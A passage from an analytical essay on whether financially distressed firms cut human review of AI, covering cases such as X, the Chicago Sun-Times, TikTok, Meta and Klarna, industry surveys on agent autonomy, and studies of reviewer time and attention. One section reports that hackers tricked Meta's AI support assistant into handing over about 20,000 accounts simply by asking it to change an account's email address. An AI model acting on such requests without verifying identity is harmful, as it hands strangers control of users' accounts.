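| TSB | None documented | Possible: savings were a reason for the project | Documented by the regulator |
| Zillow Offers | None documented | Growth target reported; stock-market pressure alleged | Reported by journalists and employees |
| Robodebt | Does not apply | Documented by the Royal Commission | Documented by the Royal Commission |

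No firm in the table was distressed, but that is only weak evidence that distress doesn't matter. Investigators study failures, so the table omits both firms that removed a human check without causing obvious harm and distressed firms that kept their checks.

Investigated failures can give a misleading picture of how distress affects oversight, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 firms use automated systems and 100 of them are in distress. If 40 percent of the distressed firms and 20 percent of the healthy ones remove an important check, that makes 40 distressed firms and 180 healthy ones. If one in 20 of these firms then has a failure serious enough for an official investigation, investigators will report on two distressed firms and nine healthy ones, even though distress doubled the chance that a firm removed a check. The other 209 firms that removed a check will not appear in any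 report.

Under these assumptions, four investigated firms chosen at random would include no distressed ones about 45 percent of the time. If distress had no effect, the figure would be about 66 percent. Finding no distressed firm among Knight, Uber, TSB and Zillow therefore does little to distinguish between the two assumptions. These four are also well-known cases, not a random sample. Four failures at nearly bankrupt firms would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many such firms had kept their reviewers.

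The SEC was enforcing a rule about trading controls, and the NTSB was trying to prevent more crashes. Neither had much reason to examine how managers had set the budget for oversight, so a financial motive could have gone unrecorded. Regulators also tend to investigate large firms that cause visible harm. A small lender that cuts its reviewers and then goes bankrupt may close before anyone examines its decisions.

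After a failure, investigators can almost always name a check that would have prevented it, such as a review by a second technician at Knight. But many other firms probably install software without a second check and never have a disaster, so these cases can't show how dangerous it is to go without one.

Smaller incidents would help fill this gap, but the public rarely hears about them. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market opened. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems needed better controls. The SEC described the incident in its order on the much larger loss of August 2012.

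## Firms that replaced or thinned human reviewers of AI, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several well-known companies have cut people who reviewed content or served customers, in most cases without a disaster serious enough to prompt an official investigation. Some of these companies were struggling to pay their debts and others were earning record profits, so they give a rough idea of whether financial distress distinguishes firms that made cuts from those that didn't.

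A layoff connected with AI doesn't always reduce oversight. Suppose a social network pays 100 people to decide whether posts break its rules, and ten others to recheck a sample of those decisions. If AI replaces the 100 and the ten stay, people still check the results. The network loses that oversight if it dismisses the ten. Reporters covering a layoff can seldom find out which kind of employee left.

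Some people do both jobs. A moderator who rules on posts that a filter has flagged is moderating content and also checking the filter's decisions. Engineers may then use those rulings as the correct answers when they measure how often the filter is wrong.

### X after its debt-financed purchase

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in October 2022. Banks lent about $13 billion of that, which the company, not Musk, had to repay. Mass layoffs began about a week later. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Owners rarely give financial trouble so plainly as the reason for cutting staff.

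Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later used its legal powers to make X disclose changes in its safety staffing. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, published in January 2024, the number of employees and contractors working on trust and safety had fallen by 30 percent worldwide. X lost about 12 percent of its contract moderators, 52 percent of the moderators it employed directly, and 80 percent of its safety engineers, whose number fell from 279 to 55.

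Contractors did most of the reviewing, so most reviewers kept their jobs. The engineers built and repaired the automated tools. Ella Irwin, then X's head of trust and safety, told Reuters in December 2022 that the company was relying on automation and had dropped some manual reviews. X therefore let its software make more decisions while losing most of the people who could tell when the software was failing. Some of those engineers were presumably writing new tools rather than checking old ones, so the 80 percent figure overstates the loss of oversight by an unknown amount.

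X also took 20 percent longer to respond to reports of hateful posts, and 75 percent longer for reports about direct messages. If 30 percent fewer people handle the same number of reports, each person has 43 percent more to do. The delay for posts grew by less than that, so either fewer reports came in, software handled more of them, or people spent less time on each. The response times don't show which of these happened or whether the decisions were right.

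X does not seem to have cut safety staff more heavily than other staff, so its case does not prove that debt leads to thinner oversight. By Musk's account, the company's whole workforce shrank from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a fall of roughly 80 percent. Safety engineers were cut at about the same rate, and moderators at a lower rate.

Musk also wanted looser moderation and let thousands of banned users return. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, blamed the combination of staff cuts and reinstated accounts, which she called "a bit of a perfect storm". A buyer with the same opinions but no debt might have dismissed many of the same people. The debt and the new owner arrived on the same day, so the staffing figures cannot separate their effects.

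### The Chicago Sun-Times' summer guide

Chicago Public Media, a nonprofit, took over the money-losing Chicago Sun-Times in January 2022. Donors had pledged $61 million, but Poynter reported in March 2025 that the launch grants would run out at the end of 2026 and that the organization was heading for "a fiscal cliff". That week, 23 newsroom employees, more than a fifth of the staff, took buyouts that the paper expected to save $4.2 million.

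Two months later, on May 18, the paper carried a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Its reading list recommended *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, neither of which exists. A freelancer had produced the list with AI and not checked it.

The AI-generated summer guide printed by the Chicago Sun-Times came from King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made inserts to newspapers. A vice president of Chicago Public Media told 404 Media, for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that nobody there had reviewed the guide and that the organization had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features. It had assumed that the supplier had its own editors. Recent buyouts therefore do not appear to have removed the person who would have caught the mistake.

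King Features banned its writers from using AI to create content, and said the freelancer hadn't disclosed doing so. Such a ban works only if somebody checks for violations. The writer trusted the AI and the newspaper trusted the supplier, so nobody at the paper had been responsible for the list when it reached readers. The same supplement appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer, where buyouts in Chicago can't have been a factor. King Features said a "handful" of publications had used it, according to The Inquirer (2025).

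Money still played a part, but before the buyouts. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* traces the insert to a deal that the paper's circulation department made with King Features to save money. The deal predated the chief executive, Melissa Bell, who started in September 2024 and later said her quick approval of it was one of the mistakes. The paper was short of cash and bought pages that its newsroom didn't have to write, and nobody in the newsroom read them. A count of dismissed reviewers would not include this loss of oversight, because the insert had never had a reviewer.

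Checking the guide would also have been cheap. The buyouts were expected to save about $183,000 per person, or some $700 per working day, so two days of an editor's time would have cost about $1,400. An afternoon spent looking up the book titles would probably have been enough.

### TikTok's London moderators

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, is very profitable and not publicly traded, so neither financial distress nor analysts' forecasts gave reason to expect the cuts.

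*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company attributes more than 97 percent of those removals to automated detection. TikTok's case for automation rests largely on that percentage, which still leaves as many as 5.6 million removals, about 62,000 a day, that depended on something else.

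More importantly, the percentage covers only videos that TikTok took down. It would stay at 97 percent even if the software missed half of all harmful videos, as long as people missed them too. It also doesn't measure how many harmless videos the software removed. To measure either kind of error, somebody has to check samples of what the software deleted and what it left up.

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what gets past the software. If so, the London moderators' work included overseeing the software. But TikTok also said it was moving its moderation into fewer places, so some of the work may have gone to people in other offices.

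Former moderators have taken TikTok to an employment tribunal, a British court for workplace disputes. They allege that TikTok dismissed them to stop them from forming a union, which the company denies. If the tribunal agrees, the London cuts will have had little to do with money or the quality of the AI. A researcher could not detect that motive by counting TikTok's moderators.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

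Meta is the strongest test of the idea that firms cut reviewers because they are short of money. In spring 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees (*Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, The Straits Times, 2026). It was reporting record revenue and profits in the months around those layoffs (Klaric, *The Pulse*, 2026).

In March, before the layoffs, Meta (2026) had announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and hand much of its content moderation to more advanced AI "over the next few years", as each system consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still design, train and evaluate the AI, and would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. As announced, the plan is close to the good version of the earlier example, in which the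 100 go and the ten stay.

The change then went faster than that. In June the Financial Times reported that AI was already handling half of the Meta review tasks that had gone to people, a figure Hutchinson (2026) repeats in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta hoped to reach 90 percent of tasks, not staff as that headline says, by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies only to certain content formats.

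Cost was one reason for the change. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, describes it as part of a wider plan to lower operating costs, which could save billions of dollars a year. Meta was also spending enormous sums on AI talent and data centers, and even a rich firm can look for savings when it wants to spend the money elsewhere.

Many of the displaced reviewers had been checking the output of software. Meta has long used both automated filters and people who decide whether a post breaks the rules. When a large language model makes that decision instead, one AI system reviews another's work, and a person may become involved only if the user appeals.

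#### What insiders and Meta each reported

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the extract in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who found it "so much more difficult now" to reach a colleague who could help with a complicated case.

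The last complaint matters most for oversight because the people who settle complicated cases and reverse bad decisions are the ones who correct the AI. By these accounts, Meta had lost some of them along with the contractors who did routine reviewing. But the accounts are anonymous, and employees who have just watched their colleagues leave may not be representative. It is also unclear how many jobs of each kind were lost.

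Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations, and that users can appeal. These results deserve weight, since human moderators make many mistakes and being human is not reason enough to keep them.

But both sides could be right, because an average can improve while some users get much worse treatment. Suppose people make five mistakes in every 100 decisions, whatever the language. A 13 percent improvement would lower the average to 4.35. The AI could reach that average with 3.8 mistakes per 100 in the nine-tenths of cases that are easy for it and 9.3 per 100 in the remaining tenth, where users would face almost twice as many mistakes as before.

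Meta's earlier figures suggest that the gains vary. In March it reported that its AI had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If one category improved by 60 percent and the average improved by 13 percent, other categories must have improved by less than 13 percent, and some may have got worse. The tests took place months apart and may have used different methods, so this is weak evidence. Results broken down by language and type of violation would settle the question, and Meta must have them if its tests were sound.

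There is also limited outside evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The group can count only the cases it hears about, and the half-year includes two months before Meta announced the new systems. A few hundred takedowns on platforms with billions of users can't confirm or refute an average error rate.

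#### A support bot without a checkpoint

Meta also gave an AI support assistant the power to act on users' accounts, including resetting passwords. Hackers tricked it into handing over other people's accounts, and Hutchinson puts the number affected at about 20,000. Klaric writes that anyone could take over an account, even Barack Obama's, by asking the bot to change the account's email address.

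Human approval of each change of address might have stopped this, as might a simple rule that the bot must first confirm the owner's identity. Klaric links this and other failures to low morale after the layoffs and to some teams losing 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to data labeling for AI training. That is plausible, since engineers who know a system well are often the ones who notice a dangerous change to it. But Klaric doesn't show that the layoffs or transfers removed an engineer who would have tested the bot.

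#### The cuts that Meta called off

Meta had planned to go much further. Klaric summarizes a Reuters investigation of Project OT, a January 2026 plan to shrink many teams by 60 percent and have a few employees oversee AI "virtual workers". Meta planned to make the cuts in May and November. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for the November round the night before the May round, while employees were in open revolt.

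Reuters traced the idea partly to executives who had visited Asian start-ups and admired how those companies were organized around AI. Imitation, one of the rival explanations for thin oversight, therefore seems to have influenced one of the richest companies in the world. The plan also shows why a headcount would be a misleading measure of oversight. Under Project OT, the remaining staff would mostly have overseen AI, so the share of employees doing oversight would have risen even as each of them had far more to watch.

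### Firms that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, replaced more than 40 customer service employees with AI voice bots in 2025. The bots struggled with customers' questions, and calls increased instead of falling, so the bank restored the jobs. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) presents this as one of several such reversals.

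These employees answered calls rather than checking a bot's answers, so replacing them was a failed attempt at automation, and reinstating them did not restore oversight in the strict sense. Customers still gave the bank a kind of feedback, because callers who got useless answers rang again and the bank could see the extra calls within weeks.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Most of the 700 had been doing the work rather than checking the AI. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. It had just reported a quarterly loss of $99 million.

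Ford's case is closer to oversight because the company automated a check and found that the replacement missed problems. Ford rehired and promoted more than 350 experienced engineers after automated quality control failed to match what veteran employees knew. The engineers looked for faults in vehicles, though, not in AI. Charles Poon, a vice president at Ford, still called AI "a fantastic tool", provided that it learned from good data.

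Amazon reportedly restored a human check on code changes made with AI. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed parts of the story and said that only one of the outages had involved AI tools. If the report is accurate, the company added oversight without adding staff, leaving its senior engineers less time for other work.

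### Whether reversing takes spare money

The table lists the main cases from the weakest finances to the strongest. The order within each half is approximate.

| Firm | Finances | People the firm cut | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Heavy debt and large losses | Most safety engineers, some moderators | Announced 100 new moderators |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Losses, with grants running out | Journalists; nobody had checked inserts | Began reviewing bought content |
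| Klarna | Losses, but able to raise money | Customer service agents | Recruited people again |
| TikTok | Profitable owner | Moderators | None known |
| Commonwealth Bank | Very profitable | Customer service staff | Restored the jobs |
| Meta | Record profits | Moderators and some who handled hard cases | Called off a second round of layoffs |
| Amazon | Very profitable | Office staff; effect on code review unclear | Reportedly required senior approval |

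Firms at both ends of the table cut human reviewers, so financial distress clearly doesn't separate the firms that cut from those that didn't. Like the investigated failures, these cases can't show whether distressed firms cut reviewers more often, because firms that kept their reviewers didn't make the news.

Financial condition doesn't neatly separate the firms that reversed course from those that didn't, either. The Sun-Times and X were both struggling, and both took or announced some step towards restoring oversight. The Sun-Times set up a standards team to review licensed content while it was still losing money. X said in January 2024 that it would hire 100 moderators in Texas, mainly to deal with child sexual exploitation, although that would replace only a small part of the 1,213 safety staff and contractors it had lost. Klarna, which also reversed course, was making losses but didn't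 face a severe financing constraint, and it listed its shares in New York a few months later.

The size of the reversal probably matters more than the firm's profitability. Reading an insert costs almost nothing. At A$100,000 each, 40 bank employees cost A$4 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of Commonwealth Bank's annual profit of roughly A$10 billion. Rebuilding teams that have lost two-thirds of their members is harder. Besides paying wages, the firm has to train new moderators, and the colleagues who would have trained them may be gone. Ford could bring back experienced engineers only because enough of them were willing to return.

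A firm also has to notice that it made a mistake. Commonwealth Bank got more calls, and Amazon's outages immediately cost it sales. A wrongly deleted post costs Meta very little, and its author may never reach anyone who can act on the complaint. Regardless of its finances, a firm will therefore probably restore workers sooner if their absence hurts the firm rather than someone else.

If money does affect whether firms reverse large cuts to oversight, distress could reduce oversight even if distressed firms are no more likely to make those cuts. Suppose 30 of 100 healthy firms and 30 of 100 distressed firms drop a human check. All 60 later want to restore it, but only 20 of the healthy firms and five of the distressed ones can afford to. A year later, ten healthy firms and 25 distressed firms still lack the check. A researcher who looked only then would wrongly conclude that distressed firms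 had been two and a half times as likely to drop it.

These numbers are invented, and seven famous companies are too few to test the idea, but larger samples exist. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 percent of American hiring managers who had eliminated a job mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. A simple first step would be to group the managers who cut jobs by their employers' financial condition, especially if the survey also asked whether the job had involved doing the work or checking it.

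## What company surveys say about human review of AI

Surveys cover hundreds of firms that never make the news, but two of the main series from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, the technology news site VentureBeat found that two-thirds of firms either let AI agents change live systems without human review or were preparing to. Early in the year, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found that 63 percent of American companies required people to validate their agents' output, up from 22 percent a year before.

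### Three rounds of the VentureBeat survey

In June, VentureBeat surveyed 157 firms with at least 100 employees for *The agent evaluation gap*. It asked whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production (the live system that customers or staff use) based on automated evaluation alone. Thirty-four percent already allowed this for low-risk agents, and 33 percent were building toward it within a year (66 percent in total, because of rounding). Another 22 percent ruled it out for the foreseeable future.

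Half of these firms had released an agent or AI feature in the past year that passed the firm's own evaluation and then failed a customer. When VentureBeat asked which limitation most reduced respondents' trust in automated evaluation, only 5 percent said they fully trusted it. The other 95 percent could include people who largely trusted it, such as a manager who found the tests excellent but hard to interpret.

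*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among firms with autonomous agents, the share allowing unreviewed changes or building toward them fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval doubled over the same period.

| | June (157 firms) | July (108 firms) | August (140 firms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
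| Allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them, all firms | 66% | Not available | 47% |
| The same, only firms with autonomous agents | 66–75% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval, only firms with agents | Not available | 20% | 42% |
| Fully trust automated evaluation | 5% | 13% | Not available |
| Had an agent or feature pass tests, then fail a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% of firms that test |
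| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability expense | 26% | 31% | 30% |

The first two rows differ because some firms have no agents. In June, 12 percent of respondents gave none of the three main answers. If all of them lacked agents, the June figure for firms with agents would be 75 percent, the same as in July. It is therefore unclear whether anything changed between June and July. The figure for all firms fell from 66 percent in June to 47 percent in August.

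The June failure rate, unlike the August rate, includes firms that do no testing before release. Without those firms, the June rate would be about 54 percent, so the increase is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

### How much a sample of 157 can show

Even if VentureBeat had picked its firms at random, chance would have affected the results. For a share p in a sample of n firms, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

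1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.66 and n = 157, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 59 to 73 percent.

VentureBeat's comparison of large and small firms is less certain than its overall results because margins of error are wider for smaller groups of respondents. In June, 70 percent of firms with at least 2,500 employees allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, compared with 64 percent of smaller firms. Large firms can usually borrow more easily, so company size is a crude indicator of access to financing. Taken at face value, the gap would count against the idea that firms short of money are the quickest to drop review.

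But with only 57 large firms and 100 smaller ones, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points. Large firms might really be anywhere from 21 points ahead to 9 points behind. About 40 of the large firms gave the permissive answer. If three of them had answered differently, the gap would have been less than one point.

The rise in trust between June and July is also fragile, because it is a change from about eight firms in the first survey to 14 in the second.

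The fall from 75 to 56 percent is too large for sampling error alone, which would be about 12 or 13 points. A change in who answered is a more serious concern, but it doesn't explain the fall either. Plumb notes that 53 percent of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, up from 44 percent in July. These decision-makers were more permissive than other respondents in both months. With July's mix of respondents, the August figure would have been about 55 percent instead of 56.

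The two groups may have differed in other ways, however. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 percent in July to 59 percent in August. VentureBeat probably reached a somewhat different set of companies in August, since it would be odd for so many firms to start using the tools in one month. It recruits each sample separately from readers and panel members who choose to take part, so it can't tell whether any particular firm changed its mind.

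### Firms whose agents had already failed a customer

In VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, firms that had suffered a failure trusted automated tests less than other firms did, yet were more likely to be removing people from the release decision. A headline by the consultancy Renascence, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), puts the share of these firms removing people at 85 percent. Since 49 percent of the 108 firms surveyed reported a failure, that would be 85 percent of about 53 firms, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

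VentureBeat concludes that failures speed up the move to autonomy, which would be worrying because firms would be responding to errors by removing the people who might catch the next one. But the same pattern would appear if failures had no effect on firms' plans. Suppose each agent has a 5 percent chance of causing a customer-facing failure in a year. A firm with two agents has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure, and a firm with 20 agents has about a 64 percent chance. The firm with 20 agents is probably also keener on automation, and was so before any failure. It would therefore tend both to have had a failure and to let agents act without human review.

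The failures also don't show that human review would have worked better. VentureBeat asked whether the agent or feature had passed the firm's internal evaluations, but not whether a person had also approved the release. If someone had, the reviewer missed the problem too. A firm that learned this might reasonably spend its money on better tests or on monitoring after release.

Monitoring was weak at many of the firms surveyed in June. Automated checks on whether an agent's answers were right were in place at 23 percent of them. About half monitored only whether an agent was running, how fast it responded and what it cost, which would not reveal that it had given a customer the wrong refund policy. Removing human approval before release is riskier at these firms, because a customer may be the first person to notice an error.

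### Why KPMG's figures look so different

VentureBeat asked about the approval of changes to live systems, while KPMG asked about the validation of agents' output. A health insurer that let an agent update its website without approval, but had a nurse check every denial that another agent drafted, would count toward both VentureBeat's 66 percent and KPMG's 63 percent. If the two surveys had covered the same firms, at least 29 percent of those firms would have given both answers.

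Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports on a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring computer networks. Ninety percent of respondents planned to pursue autonomous IT, and 77 percent required human approval. If both percentages refer to the full sample, at least 67 percent gave both answers.

VentureBeat's total also combines firms that already allow unreviewed changes with firms that only plan to. Only about a third of the June firms already allowed them, and only for low-risk agents. In August, 27 percent of all firms did. KPMG's 63 percent refers to a requirement already in force. In KPMG's third-quarter survey, 49 percent of companies barred agents from making autonomous decisions in defined high-risk cases. A firm with such a ban can still let agents make low-risk changes, such as spelling corrections, without review.

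Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the results. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed managers of business software and found that 75 percent were piloting or deploying some kind of AI agent, or had already done so, but only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying *fully autonomous* agents. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders reported by Fortune (2025), 6 percent fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, while 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks.

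An AI agent described as "autonomous" may still have human oversight. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, "with humans acting as oversight". That phrase could cover anything from approving every payment to reading a monthly report.

#### A rule that people must validate output

The rise from 22 to 63 percent in KPMG's surveys is good evidence that more companies have a rule about human validation, but weaker evidence that people are doing more checking. Some of the increase may come from companies that had no agents in early 2025 and so had nothing to validate. KPMG also describes people validating an agent's outputs rather than overseeing each of its actions.

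The difference matters more as agents do longer tasks. Suppose someone asks for a refund, and an agent looks up the customer's account, updates the address and bank details, and drafts a payment. A reviewer who sees only the amount and the reason for the refund may approve a payment to a thief. The company could still truthfully tell KPMG that a person had validated the output.

Surveys of whether companies have a rule requiring human review also can't distinguish real review from nominal review. Cigna, whose doctors signed off on denials in bulk, could truthfully have answered yes if asked whether humans validated its decisions.

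*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarizes a survey, led by Melissa Pan, of more than 300 teams with agents in actual use. Sixty-eight percent of the agents carried out fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. The teams kept tasks short because they had trouble making agents reliable and checking whether the agents' work was correct. Human involvement was therefore partly a technical necessity, and it may shrink as agents improve, whatever a firm's policy or finances. The figure is also a year old, and this technology changes quickly.

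Software developers seem to have kept some of their checks. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that agents are now among developers' main tools for writing and testing code, but manual checks still determine what reaches production. This fits the August figures better than the July ones, although individual developers and senior managers may describe the same company differently.

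### What the surveys reveal about money

None of these surveys reports its answers separately for profitable and loss-making firms or for firms with heavy and light debts, and none compares firms that cut their budgets with firms that didn't. They therefore can't show whether financial distress leads to less human review.

The closest evidence comes from a spending question in the August VentureBeat survey. Respondents chose the one reliability or evaluation expense that would grow most over the next year. Human review came first with 30 percent, followed by monitoring tools with 26 percent and automated evaluation with 21 percent. The lead over monitoring could be due to chance, but more firms chose human review than automated evaluation in all three months, which is evidence against a general rush to get rid of reviewers.

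Such a firm may still be removing a checkpoint. For example, it could stop approving each release and pay more people to handle complaints or check samples afterward. The question also measures which item will grow fastest, not how much a firm spends, so a firm that adds a second reviewer could give the same answer as one that adds 500.

Eleven percent of the August respondents, about 15 firms, expected no increase in their reliability budget. VentureBeat could check whether these firms were more likely than others to drop human approval, but any percentage based on 15 firms has a margin of error of up to 25 points. The answer also doesn't distinguish firms that froze the budget from firms that cut it, and a rich company may freeze its budget because it already spends enough.

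KPMG found that 74 percent of companies required cost reviews for agents in the third quarter, up from 61 percent. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that 93 percent of large companies were over their AI budgets. Going over an AI budget is not financial distress, and a firm with plenty of cash can afford to do it more often. If nearly every large company overspends, overspending also can't explain why some keep their human reviewers and others don't.

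Cost pressure could still affect oversight at these companies. When agents use more computing power than planned, less money is left for everything else, including reviewers. A company reviewing its costs might find that the agents are too expensive or that the people checking them are, and KPMG's question doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Surveys also contain little about haste. Hale (2026), in *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem*, describes a report's warning that rushed deployments could explain companies' lack of trust in AI. This doesn't establish that managers in a hurry skipped a review, or that they were in a hurry because money was short. Chief executives report growing pressure to show returns on AI, but the surveys that measure this pressure don't cover human review.

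The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in AI. KPMG and Deloitte sell advice on it, and the two sponsors of the survey of 603 leaders, the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, sell products for building agents. It is hard to guess which way any bias would run, because a consulting firm can sell services both to clients who want more agents and to clients who worry about controlling the ones they have.

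A less obvious bias comes from the firms that don't answer. A company that is laying off staff and negotiating with its bank is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and one that has closed can't. If the most distressed firms have also cut the most review, surveys will overstate how much human review takes place.

### Three questions for a better survey

A useful survey would measure checking and financial condition at the same firms, and it would ask about a specific AI system. Three questions would cover most of what is missing:

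1. Think of the AI system whose mistakes could do the most harm to people outside your company. Last month, what share of its outputs or actions did a person check before they took effect, and how many minutes did a typical check take? What were the figures twelve months earlier?
2. In the past twelve months, has your company broken a loan covenant, been unable to renew a loan, or paid a lender or supplier late because it was short of cash?
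3. If the amount of checking changed, what was the main reason: the AI's measured accuracy, a budget cut, pressure to meet a profit forecast, a deadline, a new rule, or an error that reached a customer?

The first question is about the most dangerous system, so a firm can't answer about a harmless one. The minutes spent on each check would reveal the worst cases of review in name only, if respondents took the figures from records rather than guessing. Asking about two dates also makes it possible to measure the change at each firm, which can't be done with VentureBeat's separate monthly samples.

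Many respondents wouldn't be able to answer the second question. Product and program managers made up 15 percent of VentureBeat's June sample, and few of them would know whether their company had broken a covenant. The survey would need a second respondent from the finance department, or researchers could match the answers to published accounts. Matching works poorly for private companies, many of which publish little.

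Answers to the third question would be the least reliable, because a manager who cut review to save money may prefer to attribute the cut to better AI, and may even believe it. Researchers should therefore compare the first two answers before relying on the third. If distressed firms reduced checking much more than healthy firms with similar systems, but most of their managers cited better AI, the managers' explanation would be doubtful.

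Such a survey would also have to include enough distressed firms. Suppose that one firm in ten is distressed, and that 40 percent of distressed firms and 20 percent of healthy ones have cut review. A survey of 140 firms would include only about 14 distressed ones, and the margin of error on the difference would be 27 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point difference. With 1,400 firms, the margin would be about 8 points. It would cost less to seek out distressed firms, for instance through listed companies' disclosures of broken covenants. With 140 of them and 140 healthy firms in the same industries, the margin would be about 10 points.

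## How well human review works when time and attention are short

A firm can save money on human review without abolishing it, for instance by halving the time reviewers have for each case. The effect depends on how reviewers were using the time that was cut. The best evidence on this comes from a government office and does not involve checking AI.

### Patent examiners with half the time

US patent examiners search earlier patents and publications for signs that an invention is old or obvious. The Patent Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, and cuts them by 10 to 15 percent at each promotion. For an artificial intelligence application, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at the junior pay grade GS-7 but 23.4 hours at GS-14.

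Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same person has less time for the same work. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Between GS-7 and GS-14, examiners' allotted hours fell by about half and their approval rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending mainly on how the researchers adjusted for experience. So for every 100 applications, a senior examiner approved 10 to 19 that they would probably have turned down with twice the time.

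Hurried patent examiners leaned toward approval because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. Rejections for obviousness fell the most, and these take time because the examiner usually has to piece together several documents. Reviewers of AI output are often in a similar position, since they can agree with one click but have to explain a disagreement. Where that is true, giving them less time should make them more likely to accept what the AI proposed.

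Some of the extra approvals could have been correct, because senior examiners may recognize a good invention faster. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of these patents had also succeeded at both foreign offices. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

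Examiners' promotions come close to an experiment on review time. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so newly promoted examiners don't get easier ones. Approval rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to fall over the following years in the same grade, so growing experience or gradual laziness can't easily explain the jumps. However, the last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own decisions, and lighter supervision might have made them careless. Approval rates also rose at earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision didn't change, but supervisors may still have been checking less.

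The examiners had less time because of a promotion rule, not because the Patent Office was short of money. The study therefore supports only one step in the argument about financial distress, which is that more bad cases will probably get through if a shortage of money reduces the time for review. Even the hurried examiners had at least ten hours per application, far more than most people who check AI output have.

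### When errors are rare

Patent examiners regularly find something wrong, since about a third of applications fail, but someone checking a good AI system may work for days without seeing a serious error. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching through images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a later paper, reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images.

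Rarer targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

In the earlier example of a $3 review, the AI made a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases, and reviewers caught 60 percent of those errors. If they caught only 27 percent, the review would be worth $1.85 to the healthy firm instead of $4.12. That is less than the review costs, so even the healthy firm would cut it. Reading an insurance claim differs from searching a picture, so the real catch rate could be higher or lower.

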